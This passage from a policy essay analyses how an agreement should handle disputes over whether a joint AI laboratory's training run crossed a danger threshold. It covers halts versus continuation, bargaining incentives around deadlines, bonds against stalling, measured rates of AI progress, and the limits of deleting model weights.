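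The joint laboratory is in the same position. If it halts, it can resume from the checkpoint on day 90. If it continues and the finding was right, some of the harm is permanent. But the option to resume has value only if the laboratory might act differently after the wait. Suppose the panel never flags a safe model but detects a real crossing with probability q. The halt then prevents qL instead of L, and the break-even probability becomes C/(C + qL). This probability rises only slightly, to 0.14, if the panel detects 90% of real crossings, but it rises to 0.23 if the panel detects 50% and to 0.60 if it detects 10%.

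If q is zero, halting is never worthwhile, because the laboratory loses 90 days, learns nothing, and faces the same choice again. At p = 0.3, halting and then continuing has an expected loss of $2.43 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for continuing from the start. Anyone who still prefers to halt wants a permanent ban, and the cost of that ban should be compared with the whole value of the model.

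An automatic halt needs an adjudicator with enough staff, access and computing power to produce new information about the disputed capability. Waiting can also be worthwhile without new information if the laboratory uses the time to make the model safer, for example by improving its security. If nobody runs tests or builds safeguards during the halt, it has no option value to offset the drawbacks of delay.

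### Economic models of risky technology

Several economists have applied this reasoning to AI. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) is about how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster. In the model, firms in many sectors decide whether to adopt the technology, society learns about the danger over time, and some sectors may be unable to go back to the old technology if disaster strikes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is more to lose. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly when they do not bear all of the damage.

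The result assumes that learning comes with time, regardless of how much people use the technology. In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans instead assumes that regulators discover harms only by watching AI in use. Delay then postpones the discovery, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse that adoption later.

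In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in one model. A firm can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. The technology is either good or bad, and both the firm and the regulator learn which it is as the level rises and as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator. It is also biased towards going ahead, either because part of the harm falls on other people or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

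Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The firm may go slower without penalty. A firm biased towards speed holds back only when it sees a good reason to keep its options open, and society benefits from that caution too. They also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such policy that the regulator would never want to abandon halfway through.

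In these terms, an automatic halt is a cap at the current checkpoint, which the panel raises or makes permanent on day 90. A reversal deadline that lifts the cap after 120 days without a ruling is harder to justify. It makes sense if the wait has produced reassuring evidence or better safeguards, or if there is nothing more to learn by waiting. Otherwise, it lifts the cap even though the reason for the cap has not changed.

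A halt is well suited to a dispute over whether the joint laboratory's existing checkpoint crossed the threshold, because the panel can settle that by testing the checkpoint again, which takes only time. If the dispute is over a prediction that the finished model will cross the threshold, a halt is poorly suited, because the panel cannot find out what that model would do without more training.

The models also leave out a good deal. Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, study the adoption of a technology across an economy rather than the training of one model. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a single firm and a regulator who can enforce any cap, with nobody outside the regulator's reach building the same technology.

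### When halting is also irreversible

Rivals are the main reason to doubt that halting is the cautious choice. Even if the laboratory reloads its checkpoint on day 90, it cannot recover a lead that a rival has taken. If the lead has value, because it brings profit or because the leader can be more careful than whoever comes next, halting also causes a permanent loss.

To include this, let R be the lasting loss from a weaker position after the halt, whether or not the finding was right. Halting is then better only when p exceeds (C + R)/(C + L). With R at $2 billion, the break-even probability rises from 0.13 to 0.42. With R at $6 billion, equal to L, halting is never better. If rivals would soon build an equally dangerous model and cause about half of L anyway, the halt prevents only the other half, and the break-even probability with R at $2 billion rises to 0.74.

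Another version of the objection concerns investors. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a general pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of low funding and slow progress, because AI progress depends in the short run on investment momentum that would be difficult to restart. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of an extremely long halt, since people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to being on fire and refusing to let someone put it out, in case you can never get warm again. Both are discussing a pause for the whole industry. A 90-day halt of one publicly funded run should not frighten investors much, though they might demand higher returns if such halts became frequent and unpredictable.

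### Alexander and Irving on unilateral pauses

In early November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving publicly disagreed about what a company should do when its rivals have not agreed to stop. Alexander's essay *Against SURA* attacks a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supporters of SURA hold that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, that their employees should quit, and that safety-minded countries should restrict AI on their own.

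Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Much of the remaining hope lies in Plan C, in which there is no global agreement and the outcome depends on the leading companies. In Vitalik Buterin's summary of the plan (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), safety-minded companies extend their lead as far as they can, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They work on making one system safe and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

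An option-value argument against stopping early is that a company's lead over its competitors gives it a limited amount of time to pause, and that time is most valuable late in development, when the company knows more about the danger and can study the actual dangerous system. A company that stops today uses up its lead on a weaker model. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, adds that precautions such as delays and extra monitoring are expensive, so only companies with a lead can take them. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would then take greater risks.

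Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It resumes if the others do not follow. Staff move to safety research and products instead of losing their jobs. The company first defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and then works with other companies and governments to improve the definition. The company can therefore lose only a limited part of its lead, and it keeps the people who care most about safety.

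Irving also disputes that it is easier to ask a company to promise to stop if everyone else does than to ask it to simply stop. To keep such a promise, managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which he points out companies tend not to do.

Alexander and Irving are closer than their titles suggest, since Alexander supports a mutual pause and Irving would let a company resume. They differ mainly on what the company does while nobody yet knows whether its rivals will stop. Alexander would have it keep training until there is a deal, which is a continuation rule. Irving would have it stop and wait to see whether the others follow, which is a halt with a reversal condition. Irving's plan still faces the difficulty he describes, because someone must eventually judge whether the others have followed. But if that judgement is wrong or late, the company stays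 stopped under his plan, whereas it keeps training under Alexander's.

The biggest weakness of Alexander's plan is that it relies on the leading companies stopping later, when their models are most valuable and their rivals are closest behind. In a later reply to Buterin, quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander accepts that the companies may fail to agree on a pause. He still rejects what he sees as unilateral surrender, and compares it to asking Ukraine to lay down its arms or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace instead compares joining the race to a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. The better side's weapons mainly endanger the enemy in Alexander's comparisons, whereas Pace's militia is a danger to everyone. Which comparison fits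 depends on how likely a careful company is to lose control of what it builds. Buterin objects that Plan C is in practice the same as a nationalist race for dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side accelerate to stay ahead of everyone else.

Lifland takes a position close to Irving's but applies it to countries. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He was responding to Dario Amodei, who had written the day before that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

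On the joint laboratory's figures, Irving's condition helps when halting alone would sacrifice a valuable lead. Suppose that halting alone for 90 days would cost $6 billion in lost lead, building up evenly, and that nothing is lost if outside rivals halt too. At p = 0.3, an unconditional 90-day halt beats continuing only if the chance that the rivals join is above about 0.80. If the laboratory instead resumes after 30 days when nobody has joined, a chance of about 0.65 is enough. With only $2 billion of lead at stake, the condition gives no advantage, because resuming brings back the full risk of L and saves little. The condition therefore suits a laboratory with close rivals, while one that is far ahead does better to wait for the ruling.

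## Game theory of delay and deadlines

The 90-day wait is fixed in the comparison of expected losses, but both sides can lengthen it. A developer can hand over its test logs slowly, a challenger can ask for another round of tests, and either can appeal. The interim rule largely determines which side wants delay, because it determines who benefits while the panel deliberates.

### What a day of delay is worth

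Suppose that a member state of the joint laboratory files the finding and also has its own AI programme. In this example, with invented figures, training is worth $10 million a day to the laboratory (the developer). A halt is worth $4 million a day to the member state (the rival), because its own programme gains ground. The dispute costs each side $1 million a day in lawyers, experts and tests.

Under the continuation rule, a developer that expects to lose nets $9 million for each day it delays the ruling. Under an automatic halt, a developer that expects to win loses $11 million a day, while its rival nets $3 million a day even if the rival's finding is baseless. A partial freeze that removes 30% of the value of training leaves a developer that expects to lose with $7 million a day, or $6 million after costs. The rival gets 30% of the $4 million a day it would gain from a full halt, which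 leaves it $0.2 million after costs.

These figures compare each day of waiting with the ruling the party expects. The full set is in millions of dollars per day and covers each side under a correct and a wrong finding, if both sides know how the panel will rule.

| Party | Continuation | 30% freeze | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, finding correct | +9 | +6 | −1 |
| Developer, finding wrong | −1 | −4 | −11 |
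| Rival, finding correct | −5 | −3.8 | −1 |
| Rival, finding wrong | −1 | +0.2 | +3 |

Only a party with a bad case gains from delay. Over 90 days, a rival with a baseless finding gains $270 million if training halts but only $18 million under the freeze, so a mild freeze nearly removes the incentive to bring challenges meant to stall. A developer that deserves to lose gains $810 million if training continues and still gains $540 million under the freeze.

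A stricter freeze makes stalling more valuable to the rival and less valuable to the developer. The rival gains nothing from stalling under a very light freeze, and its gain covers its costs only when the freeze removes more than 25% of the value of training. The developer gains the full $10 million when there is no freeze, and stops gaining only when the freeze removes at least 90% of the value. Between 25% and 90%, either side would stall if it knew it was going to lose.

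Delay is less of a problem when the parties are unsure of the result. Let u be the chance that the panel upholds the finding and f the share of the value that the freeze removes. In millions of dollars, a day of delay is worth 10(u − f) − 1 to the developer and 4(f − u) − 1 to the rival. Under continuation, f is zero, and the developer gains slightly from delay even if u is only 15%. Under a halt, f is one, and the rival gains whenever u is below 75%. But if both parties put u at 50%, neither gains by waiting when the freeze removes between 40% and 75% of the value. The freeze should therefore be heavier when the evidence for a crossing is stronger, which is a reason for the panel to take a quick first look at the evidence before it decides what to freeze.

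### Reversion points

The two sides may also settle, for instance by agreeing that training can resume with extra safeguards. The terms each will accept depend on what happens if they fail to agree, which political economists call the reversion point. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single proposal to the voters. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level set by law.

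Take a voter who would ideally spend $100 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If spending would otherwise revert to $60 million, she will vote for any budget up to $140 million. If it would revert to zero, she will vote for anything up to $200 million. The official gets more money when the alternative is worse for the voter, even though her wishes have not changed.

A change in Oregon's school funding rules later provided a real-world test. Before 1987, if voters rejected a levy, a school district's spending often reverted to zero or very little. From 1987 to 1990, it reverted to at least the previous year's amount. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejection.

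An interim rule determines what happens while settlement talks remain unresolved. Under a halt, a developer that is sure of winning in 90 days would still pay up to $990 million to have the challenge withdrawn today, and a rival with a hopeless case would accept anything above $270 million. A rival could therefore profit by filing a baseless challenge and taking payment to withdraw it. Under the 30% freeze, the developer would pay at most $360 million. An agreement can also remove the developer's reason to pay by letting the panel continue its review and keep the interim rule in place after a challenger withdraws.

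A harsh reversion point can also help the side it seems to punish. Romer and Rosenthal warned that laws which cut programmes' funding to zero unless legislators renew them could strengthen the agencies that run those programmes, because nobody would want national defence, for example, to lose all its funding. Similarly, if a halt also stopped services the member states rely on, and the laboratory drafted the terms for ending it, the members might accept weak safeguards to get the services back. A halt is therefore a better threat if it leaves those services running.

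### Reasoning backwards from a deadline

A reversal deadline changes these incentives before it arrives. To see how, start with the day after the deadline and work backwards.

Suppose the agreement halts training and lets it resume on day 120 if there is no ruling. A developer that knows the finding is correct pays $1 million a day until the deadline and then nets $9 million a day until the panel rules. Each day of training after the deadline therefore makes up for nine days of waiting before it. At the start, stalling is worthwhile only if the developer expects at least 14 days of training after the deadline. With 30 days left it needs four, and on the last day it needs one. A developer may therefore cooperate for three months and start stalling in the fourth, for example by failing to produce documents.

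If training continues until a deadline and then halts, the rival has to wait for its gain. With a 30-day deadline and a ruling on day 90, a rival with a baseless finding pays $30 million to reach the halt and then nets $180 million from it. The developer, by contrast, makes $270 million in the first 30 days, even if it is certain to lose, and has no reason to keep fighting once the halt begins.

Stepwise tightening replaces the single deadline with several. For example, a freeze might remove 30% of the value of training for the first 30 days, 60% for the next 30, and all of it after that. The next table compares, in millions of dollars, the most each side can gain by stalling with a bad case if the panel rules on day 90 and either side may give up earlier.

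| Interim rule | Developer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation for 90 days | 810 | 0 |
| 30% freeze for 90 days | 540 | 18 |
| Halt for 90 days | 0 | 270 |
| Halt for 30 days, then training resumes | 510 | 90 |
| Training for 30 days, then a halt | 270 | 150 |
| Freeze of 30%, then 60%, then a halt | 270 | 138 |

The last two rows are almost the same, so the steps hardly reduce the total reward for stalling. But they provide some protection from the first day and make less depend on any one date. Under the single deadline, a losing developer's daily gain of $9 million becomes a $1 million loss overnight. With steps, the daily gain falls by $3 million on one date and $4 million on another.

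Smaller steps have some theoretical support. *Optimal delay in committees* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2021) studies committees whose members learn from each other's willingness to endure a delay. The best scheme imposes repeated delays, but not the longest credible one after every disagreement. Members then alternate between conceding as much as they can and conceding nothing. However, these delays hurt everyone on the committee, while a training halt may benefit the rival.

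### Why parties wait until the last day

In a war of attrition, holding out harms both sides every day, which eventually leads one of them to give up and lose the contest. A dispute over a training run lacks this pressure when the interim rule benefits one side more than the contest harms it. That side can hold out indefinitely unless there is a deadline, in which case both sides may wait for it.

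*Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) reviews several models in which bargainers hold out until the deadline or close to it. In one, by Sandholm and Vulkan, each bargainer knows only its own deadline, demands everything until then, and then concedes everything. In another, by Yildiz, bargainers wait until close to the deadline because they are too optimistic about how strong their position will be at the end. Two evaluation teams that are both sure of their own tests could easily do the same.

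*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) showed that if some bargainers are genuinely obstinate, rational ones will imitate their demands and risk missing the deadline. A government might insist that it will never accept a halt, even if it would, because appearing willing to accept one would weaken its bargaining position.

*Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) reviews earlier laboratory experiments and reports that most agreements come in the final seconds. Giving bargainers complete information does not speed up agreement much, so sharing all the test results may not be enough to produce an early settlement.

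In Yildiz's model, making the deadline uncertain stops last-minute posturing. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler tested this idea in a bargaining experiment, presented in the Economic Science Association's 2026 conference session *Who Gets What and Why*. They found that a little uncertainty made impasses more common than either a fixed deadline or a highly uncertain one. Reminders about fairness or the risk of delay did not help. Letting bargainers propose a range of prices did, perhaps because a range gives the other side less to resist than a single aggressive demand.

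The stakes and the time scale were small. *Bargaining and Deadlines* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2025), a registration of a related experiment, sets the fixed deadline at 90 seconds and the uncertain one up to 16 seconds later. In an earlier experiment on almost the same task, the two sides failed to reach a deal in about 25% of the rounds in which one would have benefited both. States arguing over a training run have more time and better advice, but also much more to lose by giving in. Still, an agreement that promises a ruling "in about 90 days" has the slight uncertainty that did worst, and it would be easy to name the exact day instead.

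### Extensions and who may grant them

Whether more time helps depends on why the parties have not yet agreed. In the 2011 model, two players choose between two options. Each prefers its own unless that option is poor and the other is good, but each knows only the quality of its own. Waiting costs both players money. A player with a poor option may give way after a while, because the other player's refusal suggests that the other option is good. If neither has given way by the deadline, a coin toss decides.

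A player with a poor option is more likely to hold out if it thinks the other player's option is probably poor too. Let D be the difference in quality between a good and a poor option, and b the private benefit a player gets from having its own option chosen. The player prefers its own option if it thinks the probability that the other's is poor exceeds 1 − b/D. If D is 10 and b is 4, this threshold is 0.6. If b rises to 8, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the player will hold out even when it thinks the other's option is probably good, as long as it puts that probability below 0.8.

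Damiano and colleagues distinguish two ways talks can stop progressing. In stalling, players with poor options stop conceding for a time but concede at the deadline, so an extension harms them by postponing a deal they would have reached anyway. In a deadlock, these players would never concede in the final stretch, and an extension helps by lengthening the earlier phase in which concessions are still possible. When the initial conflict is moderate, the best deadline is the shortest one that makes players with poor options concede by the end. When the conflict is very mild or very severe, the best deadline is zero.

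The joint laboratory's panel should therefore extend its deadline if an agreed test is still running, and refuse an extension if a party is holding back a document that it will obviously produce on the last day. The model fits this case imperfectly because its players face equal costs and a fair coin toss, whereas a reversal deadline usually favours one side.

If the developer can grant itself extensions while training continues, it will always find a reason to do so, because each 30 days is worth up to $270 million to it. Requiring both sides to consent prevents this, but the party that benefits from the deadline will refuse even a sensible request. The panel is a better choice to grant extensions, although it may use them to avoid a difficult decision.

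A limit on the total time, including extensions, is essential because parties plan around the last possible date. A 30-day deadline with three possible 30-day extensions is a 120-day deadline for anyone who expects to get all three. The panel could also attach a burdensome condition to an extension, such as a stricter freeze.

### Who should bear the risk of the deadline

In 1989 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" for a rule that lawmakers deliberately set against the wishes of at least one party in order to make that party reveal what it knows. Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late and the mill stood idle. The court denied the miller his lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. This gives a miller who wants protection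 a reason to tell the carrier in advance how much depends on the delivery.

A default halt at the deadline can encourage the developer to disclose evidence promptly. The developer has the checkpoint, the training logs, the chips and the staff who built the model. If training is approved by default when time runs out, the developer gains by disclosing slowly. If training halts by default, a developer with good evidence will produce it quickly, and the panel may infer that a developer that delays has no such evidence. The party that holds the evidence should therefore bear the risk that time runs out.

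*Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022) models a two-stage project in which the informed party also controls the schedule. One side runs the project and decides what the funder learns about progress. It uses this control to push the interim deadline back as far as it can, to the point where the funder expects no net benefit from taking part. A laboratory that controls both the test results and the timetable could do much the same to its member states.

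Legislators use a similar device against slow agencies. In *Statutory Hammers*, Lipton (2026) urges the US Congress to write more "hammers", strong default rules that take effect if an agency does not act by a deadline, and mentions artificial intelligence as one possible field. He argues in part that when a court strikes down a regulation and nothing replaces it, the court seems only to have preserved the status quo, although Congress wanted regulation. A rule that lets training continue during a dispute can look neutral for the same reason, but it gives the developer what it wants until someone proves the developer wrong.

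A deadline does little if missing it has no consequence. US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines, according to Mastrodimos (2023). Sylvester (2024) nonetheless prefers ordinary deadlines that courts enforce to "hammers", which are defaults that take effect automatically when an agency misses a deadline. That may well be right for American agencies, which must obey a federal judge. But the states behind a joint laboratory may have no court that can order their panel to hurry, so they need a default more.

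A challenger could force a halt in training by demanding evidence that nobody can supply in time, even if the laboratory cooperated fully. For example, the challenger might ask for proof that no scaffold or token budget would ever let the model break into a defended network.

The agreement can meet this objection with a closed list of what each side must provide. Within five days, say, the developer must give the panel the checkpoint, the relevant logs and enough computing power for a fixed set of tests. After that, it no longer bears the risk of the deadline. The challenger must hand over its scaffold and test records, and bears the risk if it does not. Either side may ask for more, but only the panel can add to the list, and it must allow time for each addition.

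Research on the burden of proof only partially supports this arrangement. Hay and Spier (1997) found in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that a well-placed burden saves effort in getting information to a court, which fits the idea that whoever has the logs should produce them. Parisi, Pi and Guerra add in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law* that rules on proof and disclosure affect how much potential wrongdoers invest in recording evidence beforehand, so a laboratory that will bear the risk of missing records has a reason to keep good ones.

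Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, concludes by contrast that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, placing the burden of proof on the other party gives the strongest incentive for good conduct. Here, the challenger would have to prove that the developer had crossed the threshold. The two positions could be combined by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the challenger to prove from it that the threshold was crossed.

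Neither side should be penalized for delay that the panel causes. If both have delivered everything on the list and the panel needs more time, a light freeze is a reasonable fallback. It limits what each side can gain from the panel's slowness, though a developer that loses the dispute would still gain something.

### Remedies for stalling

Making the loser pay the winner's legal costs, a common remedy in litigation, would do little to discourage delay here. It adds only $1 million a day to the loser's bill, so a losing developer would still gain a net $8 million a day if training continues, and a losing rival would still gain a net $2 million a day if training halts.

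A charge for each day of the dispute can remove the incentive to delay. A developer that loses would have to pay $9 million a day if training continued during the dispute, and a rival that loses would have to pay $3 million a day if training halted. These charges are also high enough to deter parties that are unsure of the outcome, because they expect to gain less from delay. Since a government may refuse to pay afterwards, the agreement could require a bond at the start. For a 90-day dispute, the bond would be $810 million from the developer or $270 million from the rival.

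The developer's daily charge of $9 million should go to a third party. A rival with a correct finding loses $5 million for each day that training continues, but if it were paid the charge, it would come out $4 million ahead each day and start stalling too. Setting the charge is hard because only the developer knows what a day of training is worth to it. If a day is worth $30 million instead of $10 million, the developer still gains $21 million a day after paying the charge.

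A voluntary bond can also reveal who has a strong case. *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* (Guerra, Lavie and Turrini, 2025) tested this with 2,041 people in Britain, who played either the seller or the buyer of a defective phone against a computer. The seller knew whether it owed 50 or 150 points and made one settlement offer. If the buyer refused, a trial cost each of them 30 points and the seller paid what it owed. Some sellers could promise in advance to pay the same amount again to a research fund if the case went to trial. A seller who owed 150 points would have to pay the fund three times as much as one who owed 50, so making the promise is a sign of a strong case.

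The option significantly reduced the number of trials. Sellers with strong cases used it more often and settled for less. But when a seller could have made the promise but didn't, buyers rejected otherwise generous offers. A laboratory that declined to post a voluntary bond for an ordinary reason, such as a lack of ready cash, might likewise look guilty.

Compulsory bonds discourage honest challengers as well. Evaluators inside the laboratory don't gain the $4 million a day that a rival would from a halt, so they have no profit for a bond to offset, and the risk of losing the bond could keep them quiet. The agreement should exempt evaluators with no competing programme. It should also require them to disclose who pays them, or a rival will file its challenge through a friendly team.

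Requiring a minimum showing of evidence before a halt makes smaller bonds possible. Suppose the panel first spends five days on a preliminary review, which rejects 80% of baseless findings. A rival with a baseless finding then pays $5 million for the review and has a 20% chance of a halt worth $270 million to it, so it expects to net $49 million. A $49 million bond is enough to deter the rival if it forfeits the bond whether the panel rejects the finding during the review or after the halt begins. Without the review, the bond would have to be $270 million. The drawbacks are that a dangerous model gets five more days of training and the panel will sometimes turn away a correct finding. An exception for imminent danger would cover the worst cases.

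Without a limit on repeat challenges, a rival could file again as soon as it lost. Four unsuccessful 90-day challenges in a row would stop training for almost a year, earning the rival $1.08 billion and costing the developer $3.96 billion. The FRONTIER Act bars a second provisional order on materially the same facts, but in a training run the facts change every day. A sensible limit would allow a new challenge only after the model has had a specified amount of further training or scored clearly higher on the disputed test. It should also stop the developer from filing repeated appeals on the same evidence.

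Stopping the clock when a party withholds data works only if the deadline would benefit that party. If a halt expires on day 120 and the developer withholds its logs for 20 days, the panel should move the expiry to day 140. But if training is allowed to continue for 30 days before a halt, stopping the clock would give the developer 20 more days of training, worth $180 million after costs. In that case the halt should begin at once and last until the logs arrive.

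## Measured gains during a dispute and what can be undone

Twenty extra days of training give a developer a more capable model and more money. Published measurements of AI progress allow a rough estimate of how much more capable the model becomes. If the panel later rules against the developer, it can undo some of the gains by ordering the model deleted, but others will remain.

### Converting days into capability

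Some of the gains come from better training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses results from different tests to place models on a single scale, and estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. If this happens evenly, efficiency grows by a factor of 6^(d/365) in d days. After a 90-day dispute, a developer could train an equally good model with about 64% of the computing it needed at the start.

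Anthropic measures capability itself with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year until the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. METR estimates that scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

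METR also measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the coding tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

| Dispute | Gain in training efficiency | Index points at the earlier rate | Index points at METR's newer rate | Growth in time horizon |
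|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.16 times | 1.3 | 2.4 (1.9 to 3.6) | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.56 times | 3.8 | 7.3 (5.7 to 10.7) | 1.8 times |
| 180 days | 2.4 times | 7.6 | 14.5 (11.5 to 21.4) | 3.2 times |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored seven points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same index. Users noticed the improvement, but it was modest.

These averages come from successive finished models, and a single run can differ greatly from them. The index rose about eight points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in April, a gain that had previously taken about six months. A dispute over a model like Mythos Preview would therefore have involved far more capability than the table indicates. But a company's trend includes work on all its models, so halting one run forgoes only part of the company's usual gain.

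### Whether progress is speeding up

METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its estimate from the index ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

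The likely cause of the acceleration matters for how to design a freeze. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, a ban on using AI in research would have held back less progress then than it would now.

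METR's estimate has the advantage of coming from outsiders, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (its best models already score close to the maximum), so the index may miss some further gains.

OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss point to a sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to 13 of OpenAI's models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI makes an improvement equal to that from GPT-4o to the much larger GPT-4.5 in about 66 days. The philosopher Toby Ord fears that the acceleration is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but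 adds that OpenAI admits to using only a small set of test data.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An agreement should therefore not rely on a single estimate of how fast they are improving. Drafters can allow for the pace doubling, in which case a 45-day dispute would involve as much progress as a 90-day dispute does now. They could require a yearly review of the deadlines, or shorten them when an agreed index rises faster than expected.

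### How long a serious evaluation takes

The joint laboratory's panel expects to need 90 days, which is realistic. METR began its assessment of Anthropic on 12 August and published the results 85 days later, on 5 November. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company until 29 October, who interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, assessed the company's models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier. At METR's newer rate, Anthropic would have gained about nine index points in those 113 days.

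A panel with more staff and guaranteed access might work faster, though it would also have to hear two opposing sides. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in a key field since its release. A panel judging an unreleased checkpoint would not have this kind of public evidence.

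### What deletion can undo

A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the weights have never left the laboratory, they are files on known machines, and the panel can have them deleted on day 90. This depends on good security. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Many were probably minor, but given the total, it seems that even a company worried about theft should not assume that nobody has copied its weights.

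The laboratory could also train the model again after deleting it. If methods have improved at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a replacement begun on day 90 would need about a third less computing than the original. An order to delete the weights should therefore come with a ban on retraining the model.

Nobody can recall weights that a developer has released or a thief has copied, because each copy works without the original. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can switch it off, but customers keep the answers they have already received, and a competitor may have used those answers to train its own model.

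Published methods are just as hard to take back, and companies act as if they are valuable. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hesitated to publish even the loss figures because they give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Companies have other reasons for secrecy, but both accounts suggest that rivals could quickly use technical details.

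Researchers also remember what they learn during a dispute. METR found that growth in computing does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that much of the progress comes from better methods. Staff would still know those methods after a deletion and could take them to another employer. The laboratory can limit what they learn by moving them to other work on the day of the threshold finding, but doing so on day 90 is too late.

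Data and successor models made with the disputed model are a harder case. The laboratory could in principle delete both if it had recorded exactly where they came from, but the model would also have written code, suggested experiments and helped staff choose among them. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Separating one model's contribution from that much code would be very laborious, and staff would still know the results of the experiments after it was removed. These gains are best treated as permanent unless the laboratory isolates the model from the first day.

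In the decision-theory example, the case for a halt was weaker if a later ruling could undo 80% of the harm. Undoing that much is plausible if only evaluators have used the model, but much less plausible if the laboratory has used it during the dispute to improve its training software.

### No new pretraining

A freeze on new pretraining prevents the laboratory from building a stronger base model but does not affect reinforcement learning. Kaplan's post shows how much this can matter by comparing pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main figures.

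| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

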